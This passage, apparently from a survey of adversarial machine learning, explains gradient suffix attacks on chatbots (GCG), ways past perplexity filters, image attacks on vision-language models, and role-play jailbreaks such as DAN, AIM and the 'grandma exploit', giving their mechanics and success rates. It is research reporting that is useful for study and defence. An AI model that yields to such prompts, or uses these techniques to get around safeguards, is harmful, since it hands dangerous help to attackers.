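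Defenders have costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a company should accept a less accurate model in return for resistance to attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors at the same rate whether or not an input is an attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

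z = A × p

Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks that always succeed. Out of 10,000 inputs, it misclassifies 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones and all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 percent accuracy across all inputs makes the same number of errors. Adversarial training therefore reduces the company's total errors only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, and it often lowers accuracy by more than that.

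The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan made by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, or a court may order its return, but a fraudster may have moved it where it can't be recovered. If an error on an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the same calculation allows the robust model's accuracy to fall to about 86 percent.

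Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, which the simple formula leaves out. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust training and recommend changing the system around the model instead.

### What practitioners worried about

Surveys suggest that companies had reached a similar conclusion, though not always by careful calculation. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more concerned about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

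When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. The low level of preparation is striking because the sample leaned towards organisations with reason to care about security, including ten cybersecurity companies. But some of the lack of concern probably came from not knowing the risks, since only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of the subject and many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software already resisted attack.

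Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found more evidence of this when they surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Those who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Some respondents reported real cases of poisoning and of evasion, the general term for attacks that use adversarial examples. Respondents still worried more about ordinary security threats, such as stolen computing resources and poor access control. Those who considered an attack irrelevant often had a practical reason, such as deploying the model in a way that made the attack infeasible.

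A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners who could reach their models and data. Answers to that question depend less on what people know about attacks. Outsiders could generally either submit inputs and see the outputs or do neither. For each of the six kinds of attack in the survey, including evasion and poisoning, at least some systems allowed the access an attacker would need. But research papers often assumed that attackers could make far more queries, or alter a much larger share of the training data, than practitioners' systems would allow.

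The researchers recruited participants for both of Grosse's surveys through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners, rather than by random sampling. Companies can also only report attacks they have noticed, so the surveys are better evidence that such attacks occur than of how common they are.

### Attacks that leave no trace

The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's evidence can support, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients", they write on their poster, adding that they cannot prove it yet. They call the problem a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is nearly impossible to give.

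A finished page or file may not show how its maker found the changes. A gradient search and a patient person might produce the same altered logo, so Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could tell the two apart.

Their sample was also limited to pages that the detector had scored as uncertain. If the detector worked like the one Draganovic and colleagues describe, a very successful attack would have given a page a low score and kept it out of the analysts' queue. An incident database has a similar gap, because people can only report attacks they notice. Both searches were therefore more likely to find clumsy attacks than excellent ones.

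The phishing pages and the contest show that simple methods can defeat machine learning models, which remains true even if someone has used gradients in secret. The evidence that real attackers don't use gradients is much weaker, and little has been added since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade such a system, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and reports no new search.

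### Thirteen bytes in a malware file

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues later looked for a product that would be easier to attack by following gradients than by other methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), they chose the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. Most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they had Gmail's permission.

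Thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every file, so Gmail first checks each attachment for signs of known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never be sent to the PDF scanner. An attacker can therefore fool Magika instead of taking on the hard task of fooling the scanner.

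Google had published the code and weights of the version of Magika that Gmail used, so anyone could compute its gradients. Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues adapted a search method that others had developed to attack chatbots. It used the gradient to pick promising bytes, tried different values for them, and kept the change that most increased Magika's error.

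Researchers fooled Magika in 90 percent of cases by changing five bytes of a file, ignoring whether the file would still work. When they changed only bytes that wouldn't break the file, such as those in comments, 13 bytes were enough to reach the same success rate on seven common file types. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

These percentages are for Magika alone. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF from one Gmail account to another that they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail would otherwise have sent the file straight to the PDF scanner. Without that ending, some recipients' computers might fail to open it.

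The experiment shows that a gradient attack can defeat part of a security system in daily use, but not that criminals have carried one out, and Nasr and colleagues say there are very few known cases. They also acknowledge that an attacker could try random byte changes and keep the best ones, without computing a gradient. Still, their result weakens the argument that gradient attacks always take too much effort to be worthwhile. In this case, the model was public, no person would look at the altered bytes, and fooling Magika was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

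Keeping a retrained version of the model private helped only partly. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were built on one substitute model worked against the private version 35 percent of the time, and attackers could raise that rate by training more substitutes. Adversarial training reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent when it covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90 percent when it covered changes of up to 15.

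Nasr and colleagues found a better defence, which used one round of a standard encryption method to scramble the bytes with a secret key before they reached the model. An attacker could still train substitute models but would not know the key. Even an attacker who could train 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google added this defence to Gmail before the study came out.

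## Computer-generated suffixes that made chatbots comply

Nasr and colleagues adapted the search they used on Gmail's file checker from research on chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method of this kind. It finds an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a chatbot comply when an attacker adds it to the end of a harmful request. Researchers had been trying for years to extend gradient attacks from images to text, with mixed results.

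### Words have no small steps

A gradient attack on a picture changes it in small steps, but text cannot be changed this way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog".

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to search over embeddings, which Zou and colleagues found fairly easy. But the search usually ends at numbers that match no token, so the attacker has nothing to type into a chatbot.

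Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients without small steps. One of them was Daniel Lowd, who had studied good word attacks on spam filters twelve years earlier. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single one, whose place in the row identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b switches one entry off and another on, so the replacement changes the model's error J by roughly

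∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One gradient computation gives these numbers for every possible replacement, so the attacker can rank the replacements without running the model on each one. The ranking is only an estimate, because a gradient approximates the effect of tiny changes and swapping a character is a large change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from "world" to "science and technology". The attack changed about 4 percent of the characters on average, and people still sorted the altered articles almost as well as the originals. Swapping whole words was much harder. When the researchers allowed only swaps that kept a film review's meaning, they could fool a classifier on just 2 percent of the reviews.

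In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues dropped the requirement that the text make sense and looked for a phrase that would work on any input. They replaced its words one by one, guided by the gradient averaged over many inputs. Three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Another phrase made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text, and it also worked on a larger version. Once someone has found such a phrase, anyone can use it without computing a gradient.

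### Why the first attacks on chat models failed

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two of the best text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* An attack could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training. Neither attack succeeded more than 8 percent of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training.

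The attacks could have failed because the safety training worked or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems that they knew had a solution. They tried huge numbers of short strings on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a particular, very unlikely word. Then they ran each attack to see whether it could find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11 percent of the problems and GBDA 3 percent. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved fewer than a third. As with the image defences of 2018, a failed attack was little evidence that the model was secure.

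Some chat models also accept pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which the language model processes together with the embeddings of the user's words. Pixels can change in small steps, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the model's answer back to the picture. Carlini and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues had used on image classifiers. The attack made all three open models tested produce the chosen toxic phrases every time.

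Their scoring was generous, counting any answer that contained the phrase, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding. But the gap between text and pictures is too large for the scoring to explain. The pictures also proved that some internal numbers could get past the safety training, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that did the same.

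### How the suffix search works

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published such a search the next month. Their attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes, which is too many to try them all.

To compare suffixes, the search needs a score. A harmful request has many possible answers, and it would be hard to score a suffix by the whole answer it produces. Zou and colleagues therefore scored only the beginning. They chose a target phrase t that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. If x is the request with the suffix attached, the score is

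L(x) = −log p(t | x)

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model begins its answer with the target phrase. A lower score is better for the attacker. If a suffix raises that probability from one in a million to one in two, L falls from 13.8 to 0.7.

The opening matters because a language model chooses each token to fit the text so far. After a sentence that agrees to help, the most likely continuation is the help itself. The target phrase repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise score well by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

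The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time. With 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens for each, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, too many to test. The search uses the gradient, much as HotFlip does, to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each to measure the real score, and keeps the best one. After 500 steps, it has tested about 256,000 suffixes. The attack can work even when the gradient's estimates are poor, because the search tests each swap before keeping it.

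Zou and colleagues called the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It closely resembles an older method called AutoPrompt, but AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position at each step, while GCG compares swaps at every position. This difference raised the success rate on Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, from 3 to 57 percent in the hardest test, where the model had to produce an exact harmful sentence.

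The search finds a suffix that works for many requests by adding up the scores across them. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also add up scores across several models.

### From open models to closed ones

Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to build one suffix for each of two open models, then tested each suffix on 100 new ones. The suffixes worked on 98 percent of the new requests with Vicuna and 84 percent with Llama 2.

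They then tested suffixes on closed models, whose gradients they could not compute. They had optimized these suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
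| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text also gives a higher figure for GPT-4, 53.6 percent. The rates for Google's PaLM 2 are not quite comparable with the others because each attack on it got eight tries.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer easily when one model has learned from another. The researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the low success rates for newer models. They also suspected that Claude's website filtered some requests before the model received them.

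One suffix contained a readable fragment instructing the model to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which was close to the search's goal. The search found this instruction without anyone supplying it, because a chat model's tendency to follow instructions affects its score. Other suffixes had little recognisable structure.

The paper that made gradient attacks on chatbots famous also relied partly on wording devised by people, which helped where the suffixes failed. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, leaving the suffix in place, and nearly all of them then worked. The team got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request.

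Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publication and expected their examples to stop working. GCG became a standard baseline for later attacks, including the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues.

Individual suffixes can stop working when a model changes. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on copies of the same open models given some further training with LoRA, a technique that takes little compute and adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model. Suffixes that often worked on the original never worked on the copies. An attacker with access to the new copy could run the search again, but someone who had only copied a suffix from the internet could not.

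### Filtering out improbable text

Most suffixes look so unlike normal writing that a program can spot them. A language model already computes how likely each token is to follow the ones before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number for a whole text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula as

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

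where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens. If every token in a text has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of one in 10,000, it is 10,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt above a set threshold.

Within weeks of the GCG paper, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this idea in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request without a suffix, since the chat model was supposed to refuse those itself. On five open models, the filter caught nearly every prompt with a GCG suffix. It also flagged on average 6 percent of ordinary prompts, or 9 percent when it checked them in short stretches. Jain and colleagues considered that too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags, but thought the filter could work as a first check.

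They also attacked their own filter by making the search lower the perplexity along with the score L. On images, they would have expected this combined search to succeed easily. On text, the two aims conflicted, and as they gave more weight to low perplexity, the suffixes soon worked less often than the request alone.

GCG already took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on images. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting attackers by how much computation they can use rather than by the size of the change, since nobody checks whether a prompt to a chatbot looks normal. On this view, a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They also questioned whether white-box attacks on chat models were realistic, because someone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing and doesn't need a suffix.

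The perplexity filter initially worked against attacks designed to beat it, but a later attack got past it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a search that made random swaps and discarded every candidate the filter would have caught. The attack still broke a model with strong safety training.

Attacks in readable language avoid the problem, because perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not what its writer wants. A fluent lie about why someone needs dangerous information can have a lower perplexity than an honest question about code. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warned of false alarms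 on code, web addresses and mathematics.

Designers of automated attacks responded by making their output more readable. Even before chatbots, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had produced trigger phrases that looked natural to people. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found suffixes about as predictable as ordinary instructions, and filters tuned to catch GCG missed them. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a second language model to steer the search towards coherent prompts. Perplexity filters and guard models (separate models that screen prompts for harmful content) caught these prompts less often than those from other methods. The method also works without the target's gradients.

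### Suffixes against newer models

GCG works much less well on newer closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested it on six models and counted a success if any attempt worked. The success rates were 100 percent for Vicuna and 99 percent for GPT-3.5, but 15 percent for GPT-4o and 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Results on old models can therefore be misleading. *SALSA* (2026) trained a model on suffixes found by a search so that it could write new ones. These almost always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in the training, but that model is from the first months of public chatbots.

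In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used the gradients of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to attack it. They succeeded in 4 percent of attempts on standard harmful requests and 12 percent of attempts on requests for harmful code. Tan and colleagues attribute the low rates to the model's size. But they tested only about 20,000 suffixes per attack, compared with 256,000 for Zou and colleagues, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

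They also showed how much the success rate depends on the scoring. On a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, GCG succeeded 93 percent of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 63 percent when a judge model scored the answers.

Better search methods can still defeat recent open models. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents more than 30 published search methods and had them write and test improved versions. The agents did not write the attack prompts themselves. Their best program got harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens prompts for other models, up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method. Another of their programs succeeded every time against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier method succeeded 82 percent of the time.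 That test only required making the model print a single word. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing methods. The attacks also needed white-box access.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how well such attacks transfer between models. They hid an instruction in material read by AI agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages, and used GCG to choose 15 tokens to place before the instruction and 15 to place after it. They built the attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the successful ones on seven other models.

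The attacks succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger models from the same Qwen family, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at up to 7.7 percent.

Similarity between models therefore seems to matter more than size, since one of the Qwen models had nearly sixty times as many internal numbers as the small one. This means the low rates for closed models show only that an outsider with a small open model will probably fail. GPT-5 might still be vulnerable to a search that used its own gradients, which only OpenAI could run.

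Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient's shortlist with random swaps. In the two groups of tasks where they compared the versions, the random one succeeded about 33 percent of the time and the gradient one about 25 percent. At least in this setting, the attack worked because it tested many candidates and kept the best, and the gradient added little. A search in which a language model wrote and revised readable instructions did nearly twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B.

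### Pictures that mislead chatbots

Pictures can be changed in small steps, as text cannot, so the older style of attack has continued on vision-language models, which accept both. *JaiLIP* (2025) used barely visible changes to pictures to make MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, two open models, give harmful answers. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), an account of the work for Florida International University, reports that the altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful answers. Given an altered picture of a traffic light, one model explained how to run the light without getting a ticket. Both models are from 2023 and used Vicuna to produce their text, so the result is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use now.

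Attackers may not need gradients from the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the vision encoder's gradients. The attack took much less computing time and memory than an attack on the whole model and still worked against several models.

This also suggests a way to attack closed models. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the best current methods start with two pictures and change the first slightly until several public vision encoders represent it much like the second. They limit the change to each pixel with a max-norm bound, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, and take hundreds of gradient steps. If a closed model's encoder works similarly, the altered picture may fool it too.

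Such pictures fool recent chatbots. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that the researchers uploaded through the chatbots' ordinary websites. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the attack works.

A chatbot that mistakes a panda for a dog hasn't broken a safety rule, but this kind of error can do harm if an AI agent acts on it, for example when reading product pictures on a shopping site.

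The same weakness can protect people from AI systems. *Beyond Random Starts* lists several uses for altered pictures, including CAPTCHAs that are harder for AI to solve, photographs that hide a face from recognition software, and artwork that developers cannot easily use for training. The changes need to be invisible in these cases because people still have to be able to look at the pictures.

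## Jailbreak prompts written by ordinary users

Years before anyone computed an adversarial suffix for ChatGPT, Twitter users made a chatbot misbehave by talking to it. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on 23 March 2016. Within hours it repeated users' remarks and then wrote racially and politically charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

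Tay based its replies on its exchanges with the public, so a user who fed it abuse could change what it wrote to other people. In that respect, the episode resembles poisoning more than a jailbreak, because ChatGPT's weights stay fixed while people use it and a jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone types it. But Tay's users, like later jailbreakers, needed only an account and something to type.

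### Characters without rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that got round its refusals. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The user asks the model to play a different AI that has escaped ChatGPT's rules, and repeats many times, in different words, that the rules no longer apply. In some versions, the user tries to keep the model in character, for example with a score that drops with every refusal. In some, the user also tells the model to begin each answer with the character's name.

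Other prompts gave the chatbot a different character to play. Fortune (2023) described one in which the user asks the chatbot to play an evil confidant and then asks it how to pick a lock. In a prompt called AIM, the political writer Niccolò Machiavelli questions an amoral chatbot that never refuses.

In the "grandma exploit" of April 2023, a user asked Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord, to play a dead grandmother whose bedtime stories contained forbidden information. Clyde took on the role, Kotaku reported. OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, notes that users got instructions for making napalm, methamphetamine and malware this way. The prompt combines role-play with an appeal to sympathy, and researchers later tested such appeals separately.

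Most shared prompts relied on role-play. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from online forums and sorted them by structure. In 218, users asked the model to simulate another AI, and in 141 they asked it to play a character or act out an imagined scene. In most of the rest, they combined several tricks or asked for the answer in an unusual format, such as a computer program.

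To find out which parts of a prompt mattered, Yu and colleagues changed AIM one piece at a time and used each version to request misinformation. Renaming the chatbot made little difference. Removing every statement that it was immoral, or every statement that it never refused, cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these statements instead lowered it less. The prompt therefore worked largely through its meaning, unlike most of the suffixes that gradient searches found.

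### What people shared in the first year

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified the jailbreaks mainly by labels that users had added, such as "jailbreak" or "bypass". Three people then classified a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

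The collection contained 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt.

Shen and colleagues used software to sort prompts with similar wording into 131 groups. About 91 percent of the groups had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The larger groups averaged 208 days and reached seven of the 14 sources. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to post a prompt publicly, to avoid detection.

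The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered the question. If the question was how to build a botnet, for example, describing what a botnet is did not count.

On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, the prompts succeeded 68.5 percent of the time on average, and the best one 99.8 percent. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

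The average overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-3.5 answered 41 percent of the questions without one. The model rarely refused questions about political lobbying or legal and financial advice, which were among the restricted areas. For lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the share of questions it answered from 96.7 to 89.6 percent. They had a much larger effect on questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 percent of these when asked directly, 51.7 percent with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

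A prompt can also stay online after it stops working. Shen and colleagues ran the same test on three versions of GPT-3.5 released during 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but mostly failed in November. The November version was no more likely to refuse the questions when they were asked directly, so OpenAI had apparently acted against the jailbreak prompts. With some of the old prompts in place, the model would not even add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

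The safeguard was easy to get around. Putting random typos in 10 percent of the words raised the highest success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 percent. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80 percent of the time unchanged.

### Two reasons why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for such failures. One, which they called competing objectives, is that following instructions can conflict with refusing harmful requests, a conflict that role-play prompts exploit. Training a model to produce likely continuations of text adds to the conflict, since an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

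A film website's chatbot might be trained to follow users' instructions but also to keep endings secret. If a user asks it to play an excited friend who has just left the cinema and can't stop talking about the last scene, it can't easily play the part well without giving away the ending.

Wei and colleagues called their other explanation mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Suppose the film chatbot picked up Morse code from the internet, but the examples that taught it to keep endings secret were all in plain English. If a user asks in Morse code how a film ends, the chatbot may answer.

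Wei and colleagues tested the two explanations by using them to design new attacks. They tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The methods included a control that left the request unchanged and several popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreaks. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red teaming and judged every answer by hand.

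"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested for competing objectives by comparing two of the attacks with near-copies that lacked the part supposed to cause the conflict. One attack instructed GPT-4 to begin its answer with an eager phrase, after which a refusal would be unlikely. This was a plain-English request for the kind of opening that Zou and colleagues' suffix search aimed to produce. The attack worked on seven of the 32 requests, but on only two when the phrase was replaced with "Hello!". Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on eight requests, and on none when the rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but both results are what the explanation predicts.

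The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 requests and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 11, but GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only one because it usually couldn't make sense of the text. AIM, written in ordinary English, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. GPT-4's greater ability to understand text thus made it more vulnerable to an unfamiliar trick, even though it resisted a familiar one better.

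Combining techniques worked best. One combination succeeded on 94 percent of the 32 original requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude. It did about as well on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked directly. For each of the original requests, at least one attack worked on each model.

AIM succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request inside one of these role-play prompts, much as the later version of GPT-3.5 refused simple arithmetic. These refusals suggest that both companies had made their systems react to the form of a known attack, whether or not the request was harmful. Claude remained vulnerable to attacks in other forms.

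Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve either problem. Developers would still be training models towards conflicting goals, and each new ability would give attackers another way to phrase a request. They argued that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request written in it.

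The experiment shows that the explanations are useful for designing attacks, but it does not show what happens inside the models. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation, combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

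### Attackers with only a chat window

These prompts changed the threat model. Zou and colleagues' attack required an open model and a long computer search, but someone who pastes in a role-play prompt needs only a browser. This attacker has black-box access, writes no code and may know nothing about machine learning. Any ChatGPT user could try such a prompt, and the service already had more than 100 million users by the time Yu and colleagues wrote their paper.

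Most users would not have to invent a jailbreak prompt, because one person can write one and thousands can copy it. Unlike a suffix, a role-play prompt is also easy to repair when it stops working, because anyone who can read it can reword it. Shen and colleagues found that even typos could be enough to make a prompt work again.

The same trick often works on several companies' models. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, says a single conversational jailbreak affects seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It considers such jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but warns that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails or malware.

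Yu and colleagues tested whether people without expertise could also write jailbreaks. They asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Participants saw no examples beforehand and could try as many times as they liked. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking as low.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and the model always refused. Adding a line that told it to ignore its restrictions didn't help either. Many then found their own ways to disguise the purpose. Some claimed the story would protect someone from harm, for example by teaching people to recognise fake news. Everyone who used this approach obtained at least one detailed story. Novices' prompts were more varied than those of the self-described experts, most of whom imitated well-known jailbreaks.

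Experts still tended to get more detailed answers and succeed more often than novices, some of whom never succeeded. Letting participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference.

The task was also fairly easy. In Yu and colleagues' tests of shared prompts, misinformation was one of the two kinds of content that models produced most readily, and GPT-4 was much more resistant than GPT-3.5. All the participants had used ChatGPT before, and most were under 36. The study shows that a beginner could get a 2023 chatbot to write fake news, but it doesn't show that a beginner could get usable instructions for a weapon.

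Many of the prompts that people copied came from more dedicated authors. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 of which did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active user posted 36 over 250 days, discussed strategy with other users and quickly adapted the prompts to newer models such as GPT-4.

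Fortune described the early jailbreakers as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. One of the best-known hobbyists is Pliny the Prompter, who claims to be a white hat hacker, someone who looks for security flaws without criminal intent. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reports that Pliny used OpenAI's own tool for customising ChatGPT to publish a version of GPT-4o without its usual restrictions. The jailbreak was on OpenAI's website, so the company was able to remove it, and did so within hours. It had no such control over prompts on Reddit or Discord.

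The term "non-expert" fits many of the people who can use a jailbreak, but it is less accurate for those who write the most successful ones. People who write jailbreaks regularly have expertise gained from long practice with chatbots, which does not require knowledge of gradients.

### Old prompts on newer models

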